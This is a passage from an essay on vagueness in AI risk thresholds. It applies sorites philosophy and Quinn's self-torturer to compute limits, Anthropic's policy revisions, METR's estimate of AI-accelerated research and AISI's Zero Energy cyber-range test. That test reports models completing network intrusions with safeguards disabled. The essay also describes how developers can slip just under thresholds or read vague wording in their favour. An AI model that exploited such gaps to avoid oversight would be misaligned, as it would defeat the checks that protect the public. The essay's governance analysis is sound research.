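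Endicott (1997) argues in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes the law leaves open, so they should not refuse to decide borderline cases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position when a model gives help that is borderline "meaningful". The framework may not settle whether the help counts, but the company still has to decide what to do with the model.

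### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act draws a precise line at 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The figure refers to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. An American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶.

The main advantage of such a figure is certainty. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, and outsiders can check the number without agreeing on what "dangerous" means. In a 2024 public consultation that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their expert survey, 12 of the 45 participants mentioned that compute is quantifiable. One also thought a compute threshold would help regulators focus on wealthy companies and spare smaller ones.

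But the reason to regulate these models is the harm they might do, and compute measures that only indirectly. Twenty-five participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. A small model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that only translates novels. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that intolerable risks do not always require large training runs, especially as models that anyone can download become cheaper to adapt.

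Developers can also get below the line without making a safer model. Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and then finds a method that needs a fifth less compute. It can train an equally capable model with 0.96 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. It might do this only to save money, but the threshold gives it another reason. Removing duplicates and poor material from the training data can also improve a model without adding compute.

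MacFarlane mentions a film about The Garth, a Welsh hill, that shows the same trick in the other direction. Official maps of Britain counted a hill as a mountain only if it reached 1,000 feet, so the villagers carried material to the top to raise it past the line. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The experts in the survey agreed that thresholds are open to this problem.

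A precise threshold gives developers an incentive to adjust a model so that it falls just below the line. A vague standard is harder to sidestep this way because nobody knows exactly where the line is, but developers are tempted instead to interpret a phrase like "significant help" in their own favor. Outsiders may find that harder to detect than a change to the model.

These weaknesses matter less if crossing the line has modest consequences, which fits Kolber's case for smoother laws. If 10²⁵ operations led only to a closer look at a model, a misplaced line would mean that some models were tested unnecessarily or that a dangerous one was missed at first. Most experts in the survey rejected compute as the only test of unacceptable risk. On average, the experts gave some support to using it to select models for further scrutiny, although those from the private sector were slightly opposed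 even to that.

### Would two evaluators agree?

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended that companies use specific, testable observations to define each threshold clearly enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. Raman and colleagues repeated the recommendation in 2025.

The observers have the same information, so missing facts cannot explain their disagreement. If they still disagree about a case after the company has removed any ambiguity and named its baseline, the company has not decided what its words require there.

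Before adopting a threshold, a company could check its wording by giving five outside reviewers the same files on twenty imaginary models and asking which ones provide "significant help" to novices. If the reviewers agreed on every model below 50 or above 70 but split on those in between, the company would know which cases its wording left open. It could then try a more exact version, such as "raises novices' success on this laboratory task by at least ten percentage points", and see whether the reviewers still disagreed.

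Agreement shows that people can use a line, but not that the line is in the right place. A threshold also has to fit the reasons for having it. Evaluators would agree almost perfectly about which models had used more than 10²⁵ operations, and even more readily about which had names beginning with G.

Testable thresholds may also leave out some important risks. The UK government thought it unlikely that any set of predefined tests could detect all the identified risks reliably enough. It suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings, but evaluators may disagree about how to weigh this evidence. A company therefore has to accept some disagreement if it wants its assessments to cover dangers its tests miss.

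### Who should decide, and on what grounds

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings most relevant to choosing a line.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
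| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted thresholds to have a justification, but they did not agree on what kind. For thresholds stated as a level of risk, they gave similar, moderate support to expert opinion, standards from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. They supported outside verification much more strongly than the use of numbers, even though numbers are usually easier to verify, and almost a third were neutral about using numbers.

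The survey records opinions and provides no evidence that panels set better thresholds than companies do. It also never asked participants directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have suggested to them that they are.

The concern about conflicts of interest is more serious if the line is a decision, because a company can then choose a convenient one. If the boundary were hidden, the company's interests might bias where it looked but could not move the boundary. The experts' preference for panels makes sense if the line is a decision, because the people who bear the risk have a claim to take part in the choice.

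Whoever draws the line needs criteria for where to put it, because having to draw it somewhere is not a reason to choose any particular point. Suppose a company concludes from its threat model that novices who try to make a weapon usually fail at one laboratory step. In its tests, models scoring below 55 almost never help with that step, and models scoring above 65 usually do. The company then has a reason to put its line between 55 and 65 rather than at 75. Any score within that range would be suitable, so it may choose 60 because the number is easy to remember.

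Giving reasons for the line also helps outsiders judge later changes to it. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies revise their frameworks without a change log and an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate update from a weaker commitment. Suppose the company moves its line from 60 to 70 in the same month that its new model scores 66. If it had justified 60 by pointing to the laboratory step, outsiders can ask whether new evidence about that step supports the change.

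A company that never chose a number can avoid this question. For Gibbard, settling something a plan left open is not a change of mind. If the policy said only "significant help", the company could release the model at 66 and call this a clarification. If it had published a line at 60, it would have to admit changing its policy, which is one reason to commit to a line in advance.

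## Is the difficulty vagueness or missing evidence?

A company that has committed to a threshold in advance may still be unsure whether a new model has crossed it. The doubt may come from missing evidence about the model or from the threshold's wording.

The problem is missing evidence if knowing exactly what the model can do would settle whether it has passed the threshold, and vagueness if reviewers with that knowledge would still disagree.

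No company has such complete knowledge, so a company may not know whether its problem is vagueness or missing evidence. Suppose a noisy evaluation puts a model between 30 and 60 on the example scale. A better test would show that the model is clearly not dangerous if its true score is 35, but that it is a borderline case if its true score is 55.

The company can adapt the earlier check with imaginary models. Before running a better test, it can ask reviewers for a verdict on each possible result. If they agree on every result, only evidence is missing. If they disagree about the results in the middle, the wording is vague for those results.

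This test gives different results for recent decisions about biological weapons, AI research and cyberattacks, although the companies and evaluators involved did not apply it themselves.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without establishing that any model had passed the threshold. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers.

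When it released the third version of its policy the following February, Anthropic (2026) explained that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example.

By then, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Suppose every model that scores above 50 on the example scale passes a quick test. A fail would show that a model scores 50 or less, but a pass would leave open every score from 51 to 100, some of them borderline and others clearly dangerous. More tests of the same difficulty would not narrow that range.

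Anthropic also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study of practical laboratory work. In its February announcement, the company did not say how many people took part or how much the model helped them. It said only that the results of its efforts to gather more evidence remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish. The 153-participant trial that CSIS describes has the same limitation, because it tested models from mid-2025 and companies had released stronger ones by the time CSIS discussed it in 2026.

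Suppose a trial takes ten months and a company's best model gains two points a month on the example scale. If the trial tests a model that scores 55, the company's newest model will score 75 when the results arrive. The results may settle the original question, but the company will then have to decide about a different model.

A late trial can support a decision to strengthen safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence for relaxing them. If the old model helped novices a great deal, a new one that is at least as capable in every respect would probably help them at least as much. But if the old model made no difference, the new one still might.

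Anthropic said that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and the reason it gave was that the science of evaluation could not yet provide conclusive answers. That is a lack of evidence rather than a problem with the wording. If an ideal trial showed that a model raised novices' success at a key task from 10% to 60%, almost everyone would agree that it helped them significantly, but hardly anyone would if success rose only to 10.5%. The vagueness of "significantly" would matter only if the result fell somewhere in between, and Anthropic did not know whether it would.

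A threshold can also become less vague without becoming easier to test. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. The model has to replace expertise that only a small number of specialists (for example, hundreds) have, and the weapon has to be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. These details leave fewer borderline cases than "significantly help" does. But a full test would still be unethical, so the missing evidence is a bigger problem here than for known weapons.

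Anthropic could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards on the basis of doubt alone because they were affordable. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would also help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty made that harder. Governments that wanted to help would need to know where the uncertainty came from. If evidence was missing, they could fund faster trials, but if the wording was vague, they would first have to agree on how much help from a model counts as significant.

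### A factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more precise because it contains numbers. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- The company observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
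- The baseline covers both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research, rather than to factors such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

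Anthropic had been finding it harder to rule out this kind of capability for some time. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for AI research, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from that month and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about AI research. METR considered part of the evidence, a survey about the use of the model, weak because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

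In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

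METR read the private version and used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold, but they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low.

The threshold of two is precise, and 1.97 is below it by only 0.03. METR's main benchmark estimate in November had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is more than forty times as wide as that gap. Anthropic publicly gave a definite answer to a question its evidence could not settle. A precise threshold makes this mistake easy, because a company can report which side its estimate falls on without saying how close it is.

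### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free. The team did not try any unreleased models.

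Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other work. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
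|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, which better testing could reduce. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is harder to interpret because, according to Brinsa, it depends on how the analysts assume difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

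Some of that range might remain even if METR knew exactly which tasks every model could do. Suppose models learned to do 100 new routine tasks and 10 new hard ones last year, and 150 routine tasks and 30 hard ones this year. Progress was 1.5 times as fast on routine tasks and 3 times as fast on hard ones. If the two rates count equally, the average is 2.25, which is above the required factor of two. If routine tasks count three times as much, the average is about 1.9, which is below it. The verdict depends on the weights, and Anthropic's phrase "aggregate capabilities" is vague because it does not specify them.

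The baseline raises problems of both missing evidence and vagueness. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger, and better historical data could show whether it did. Anthropic's researchers already used AI for some of their work during METR's baseline period. Someone has to decide whether that help was "significant", and therefore whether the period can serve as a baseline.

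The condition about causes is also vague, but this may not matter. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. An 80% share is clearly "substantial", though 30% might be borderline. The main doubt is therefore about METR's guess, which METR called substantially uncertain. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

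Anthropic's employees thought AI had a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure productivity, while the threshold is about how quickly AI capabilities improve. An employee may set up experiments 12 times faster and still have to wait for a training run. An earlier version of the threshold could have meant either productivity or the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic removed the ambiguity in April after readers pointed it out.

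*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for the last of Anthropic's conditions.

Outsiders know less than METR because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers speed up. Publishing them would let other people check METR's reasoning, but it might not end the disagreement. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

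### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Shortly before METR published its study, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence.

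On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a new version of the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the safety report covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also covers the progress Anthropic expects from later models.

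The threshold covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes. Even complete knowledge of today's models might not settle whether progress will double next year. This uncertainty is mostly ignorance about the future, and time will reduce it.

But "expect" is also vague. Suppose Anthropic's forecasters put the chance of a doubling at 60% within six months and 90% within two years. The policy does not give a minimum probability or a time limit, so a reviewer who had read every forecast might still not know whether the company "expected" a doubling. In November, Anthropic chose a reading that brought the threshold forward. A company that wanted to avoid new obligations could use the same vagueness to delay them by saying that it considered a doubling possible but did not yet expect one.

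### The Zero Energy test

The evidence about cyberattacks is much clearer. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range yet. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI models can practise attacks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way into a company network on their own.

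Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices for defending a network and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, had no weak path deliberately included for models to find.

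| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

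Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of that result if the runs were independent. But even 78% would be far from GPT-5.6 Sol's record, so the small number of runs hardly affects the comparison.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. This is a good reason not to treat the results as a measure of public risk, but it does not count against using them to judge a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do without its safeguards.

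Two other conditions made the attack easier. Nobody was actively defending the network, whereas a real security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI could learn how much these conditions helped by adding defenders and correcting the error, so the uncertainty about their effect is due to missing evidence.

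### What the result means for the "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already concluded that both Astra models met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so AISI's test was an outside check on the company's judgement. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's developers do not yet know about) of every level of severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

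Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability. The models had to find their own way into a network with strong security controls and complete the attack without help. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met the threshold.

But "hardened" is vague. Zero Energy was clearly better protected than a typical small company's network, but a critic could say a network is not fully hardened unless somebody is watching it. Another test, with active defenders, would give the critic a clearer case to judge, though it would not settle whether the original network was hardened, because everybody already knows how AISI protected it.

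The evidence for the first ability is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". Reviewers who knew these figures could still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra could attack "many" hardened systems. They would not need to settle this to rate the model Critical, because either ability is enough.

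### Pagin's central gap

The philosopher Peter Pagin's work on vagueness helps explain why Zero Energy gave such a clear verdict. In an essay in the book *Cuts and Clouds*, Pagin argues that vague words work well when the things people are talking about have a "central gap". Each of them is then a clear case on one side or the other, and the two sides are further apart than the small differences covered by the principle of tolerance.

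Suppose a company's six models score 28, 33, 38, 82, 87 and 92 on the example scale, and tolerance covers differences of up to five points. The company can accept that a difference this small never changes the verdict on its models. The sorites argument can move from 28 to 33 to 38, but the next step is 44 points, which is too large. A line at 45, 60 or 75 would sort these six models the same way.

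If the company instead had nine models, scoring 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 80, the argument could be applied across the series in five-point steps. Any line would separate two similar models, and the choice of line would decide how the company treated several of the models.

OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify how often a model must succeed before it "can" carry out an attack. But on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail and both Astra models would pass whether OpenAI required success in a quarter, half or three-quarters of runs.

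Progress on an earlier AISI range was more gradual. *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

It is not obvious whether a model with that record "can" carry out the attack. An attacker with five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), but one with a single attempt would probably fail. More test runs would give a better estimate of the 30% success rate, but they would not show whether 30% is enough to say that the model "can" do it.

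Anthropic's AI research threshold had no central gap either. The company's August estimate was just below two, and METR's November estimate was about two. Both are so close to the threshold that small changes in the baseline or the task weights could change whether it counts as crossed.

A gap can also depend on the design of a test. Suppose a model has to complete a 32-step attack without retrying any step. If it has a 90% chance of success at each step, independently of the others, it will finish about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time. A test that recorded only complete attacks would show a large jump, while a test of single steps would show a modest improvement. The jump is more relevant to OpenAI's threshold, which is defined in terms of a complete attack.

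Central gaps may not last. Pagin thinks people can usually ignore the cases in the gap, but that vague words become incoherent when people have to consider them. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, and a partly trained copy of Astra might solve Zero Energy in four runs out of twelve. A rival's model might do the same, and AISI expects to test models from other companies. OpenAI would then have to decide how often a model must succeed, which it didn't have to do for Sol and Astra. Choosing a figure would be easier now, before anyone knows which models it will affect.

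## Judging each model against the last

As the gaps between models shrink, a company can defend each release by comparing it with a model already on the market. Suppose companies release models that score 40, 44, 48 and so on up to 80 on the example scale, and their tests cannot detect a difference of less than five points. Each company compares its new model with the latest one and truthfully reports that it found no increase in danger. After ten such reports, a model that scores 80 is on sale without strong safeguards. Comparing it with the model that scored 40 would have revealed the difference.

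The sorites paradox reaches the same bad ending by the same small steps, but each of its steps assumes that if one version is not dangerous, the next one up isn't either. The companies make the weaker claim that each model is not much more dangerous than the last, and every one of these claims can be true. The model at 60 really is not much more dangerous than the model at 56. The mistake is to treat that as a sufficient reason for release.

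### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar series of choices in 1990. In Asgeirsson's version, a person wears a device that delivers electric shocks. Its settings are numbered from 0 to 1,000, and nobody could feel the difference between neighbouring settings. The device starts at 0. The person can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, and they get the same offer after each increase.

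Every offer looks like a good deal, because $10,000 is a lot of money and the extra pain is imperceptible. But someone who always accepts will end up at 1,000 with $10 million, in such pain that they would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

Quinn blames a standard idea in decision theory, that a rational person treats every choice as a fresh start and takes whichever option has the best expected result. His remedy is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. A person who decides to stop at setting 200 must refuse the next $10,000 when they get there, even though earning it would bring no noticeable increase in pain. Quinn accepts that this means sticking to the plan even when changing it would better serve the person's preferences. The same strategy could help with overeating or smoking, where one more bite or puff never seems to matter.

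Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman don't think the person needs to pick an exact setting beforehand. The person wants to make enough money and to have a relatively pain-free life. Both are "vague projects" whose success depends on the whole period rather than on any single choice, so the person may stop anywhere within a fuzzy range, as long as they do stop. This is less rigid than Quinn's remedy, but it would be a risky rule for an AI company under commercial pressure, because at almost every point in the range the company could say that it will stop slightly later.

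### Is the puzzle a sorites?

The philosopher Luke Elson argues that the puzzle is a sorites about which increases are worth $10,000. The earliest clearly are and the last clearly are not, but it is vague where the change comes. Elson can then reject the claim that if one increase is worth the money, so is the next. Asgeirsson points out the odd consequence that, on this view, going from 999 to 1,000 would not be worth $10,000, even though the person could not feel any difference.

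Asgeirsson thinks the self-torturer puzzle is not a true sorites. In a sorites about baldness, we have independent grounds for the verdict on the first man, and the principle of tolerance extends that verdict along the row, so we can escape the paradox by rejecting the principle. The self-torturer's choices don't depend on tolerance. Someone at setting 600 can compare it with 601, find no difference in pain and a gain of $10,000, and accept without considering any earlier choice. Since every step has its own support, there is no faulty step to reject. To avoid the bad ending, we have to reject part of the set-up, such as the rule that a rational person takes the best option at every choice.

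Asgeirsson also tries a more radical solution, a logic developed by the philosopher Elia Zardini in which several valid steps do not always combine into a valid argument. This blocks the sorites, because verdicts further along the row have less support, until only the chain of reasoning is left to support them. It doesn't block the self-torturer, because every choice there keeps its support.

A supporter of Elson could answer that an increase may do harm that nobody can feel, since the increases together produce the pain at 1,000. This is debatable for pain, which is arguably only as bad as it feels. The answer is much more convincing for AI, because a model can be more dangerous than the last one whether or not a test detects the difference.

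None of these philosophers applies the puzzle to AI, but their disagreement affects what companies should do. If a chain of releases were only a sorites, a company could avoid the problem by no longer inferring that a model is safe because the previous one was. If the chain is more like the self-torturer's case, the company could examine every step separately, find each time that the benefits outweigh any harm it can detect, and still end up at 80.

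Suppose each of the ten releases earns its developer $1 billion and adds $2 billion of expected harm to other people, too little for the tests to detect. A company that counts undetected harm as zero sees a gain of $1 billion every time. After ten releases, the companies have earned $10 billion and the expected harm has grown by $20 billion. Examining each step more closely may not help if the tests are too weak. But a regulator could compare the models at 40 and 80, estimate the total harm added between them, and count a tenth of it against each release. It could also choose a stopping point, as Quinn recommends.

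### Marginal risk and moving baselines

AI companies often assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk on some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, found that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Drawing on Alaga and Chen (2025), the review warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline keeps shifting and total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

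*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work in criticising companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. It argues that companies may come to treat a growing potential for harm as acceptable progress if they compare new models with earlier AI systems rather than with humans or tools that don't use AI. In 2025, Raman and colleagues objected to comparing a new model with every other available model, because some widely available ones lack adequate safeguards and could already cause significant harm.

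The sorites paradox alone cannot show that companies will slide down this slope. Asgeirsson notes that respectable slippery slope arguments depend on evidence about the likely consequences of accepting a judgement or rule. Here, that means evidence that companies use moving baselines and release models because of them.

There is also a good argument for judging models by marginal risk. If attackers can already download a model that scores 70, a second model with the same abilities gives them very little. Withholding it would cost the company sales and prevent almost no harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that for dangers AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, a threshold should usually refer to the increase in risk rather than the total.

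The same paper says that companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Percentages can also hide growth across a series of releases. If a type of attack is expected to kill 100 people a year and each new model raises that figure by 5%, the figure is about 265 after 20 releases, although no single model raised it by more than 5%.

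The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is strongest when the new model adds nothing and the old one is certain to remain available. If the old model runs only on its developer's servers, a government could order the company to withdraw it. But the withdrawal would achieve little once three rivals had released equivalents, each on the grounds that its own model added nothing.

Companies can also use rivals' future models to excuse releasing their own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two companies could each justify releasing a model at 70 by pointing to the other's plans, before either model was available.

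Whether small increases can escape notice depends more on whether the baseline moves than on whether it includes AI. The table shows the baselines in four developers' frameworks. Amazon's comes from its cyberattack threshold, as Jackson and colleagues recorded it in January 2026.

| Developer | What it compares a model with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A world without generative AI | No |
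| OpenAI | The tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic | The best models of 2023, for novel weapons | No |
| Amazon | "other publicly available research or tools" | Yes |

Small gains measured against a fixed baseline add up until they are large enough to count. Amazon's baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a better tool, so a model could be far more dangerous than anything available in 2023 and still not offer the "material uplift" that Amazon's threshold requires. Jackson and colleagues say most frameworks compare models with the current state of the art, but this criticism fits Amazon's wording better than it fits the other three baselines.

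A policy with a fixed baseline for its threshold can still rely on comparisons elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. If every company had such a rule, each could relax its safeguards a little after another company had done so.

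### When a company moves its own line

Quinn's remedy fails if the person can choose a new stopping point on reaching the old one. Yet a company that never revised its thresholds would be stuck with its early mistakes. MacFarlane's conditions for drawing a sharp line also suggest that the company should expect to revise its thresholds as tests improve. Outsiders therefore need to tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to avoid stopping.

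It is hard to judge a change to a threshold when the company does not explain it. Jackson and colleagues report that under an early version of OpenAI's framework, a model could count as high-risk for cyberattacks if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and the researchers could not find out why. The figure may have been a poor measure of danger, but its removal alone does not show that.

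Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. There is a good case that this was a correction, because automating a junior researcher's work is less alarming than transforming the pace of the whole field. In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to weaken its policy.

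A critic could reply that splitting a threshold can postpone the strongest response, if an ability that might once have triggered it now triggers a milder one. The update also committed Anthropic to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. This gives the company a regular chance to correct mistakes, but it also means reconsidering where the next threshold belongs just after crossing the last one, which is how Quinn's self-torturer gets into trouble.

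Companies can also keep a threshold but change the safeguards it triggers. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company described this as a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop, but the timing makes it look more as if Anthropic was adjusting the standard to what it could achieve.

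The February 2026 restructuring was much larger. Earlier versions simply required set safeguards at each capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from a more ambitious set of measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", although it will grade its own progress towards them.

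Anthropic gave three reasons: what it called a "zone of ambiguity" had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

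On this account, the restructuring corrected a promise that Anthropic could not keep. A stopping point is useless if nobody will stop there, and it is more honest to admit this early than to wait until a model reaches that point. Anthropic also added regular risk reports covering all its released models, with outside review in some circumstances. These reports could reveal a slow rise in total risk that separate reviews of each model would miss.

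Anthropic said that it was making the change "before we reach these higher levels", but a critic could take that phrase as evidence that it moved the stopping point. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. The first version of the policy included a commitment to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. The self-torturer is also free to stop at every setting, but this freedom doesn't help without a decision about when to stop.

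One useful test of a raised threshold is whether the company has learned something new about the danger or about the drawbacks of stopping. If a trial shows that a capability is less harmful than the company feared, the company has a reason to raise the threshold that it could not have had when it set it. The March 2025 split fits this description fairly well because it distinguished two abilities that pose different risks. Two of Anthropic's three reasons for the 2026 restructuring were about the difficulty of acting alone, and the third was uncertainty, which is usually a reason for caution. The restructuring therefore moved the stopping point, at least in part, even if the old one had become unrealistic.

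Small edits to a policy can accumulate too. Anthropic updated the new policy three times between February and May 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as one that gave the company's oversight trust power to approve external reviewers. But a reader who only compares each version with the one before could miss a gradual weakening, just as a reviewer could miss a gradual rise in capability. Anthropic keeps old versions online, so outsiders can compare the latest with the first.

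### Waiting after a large step

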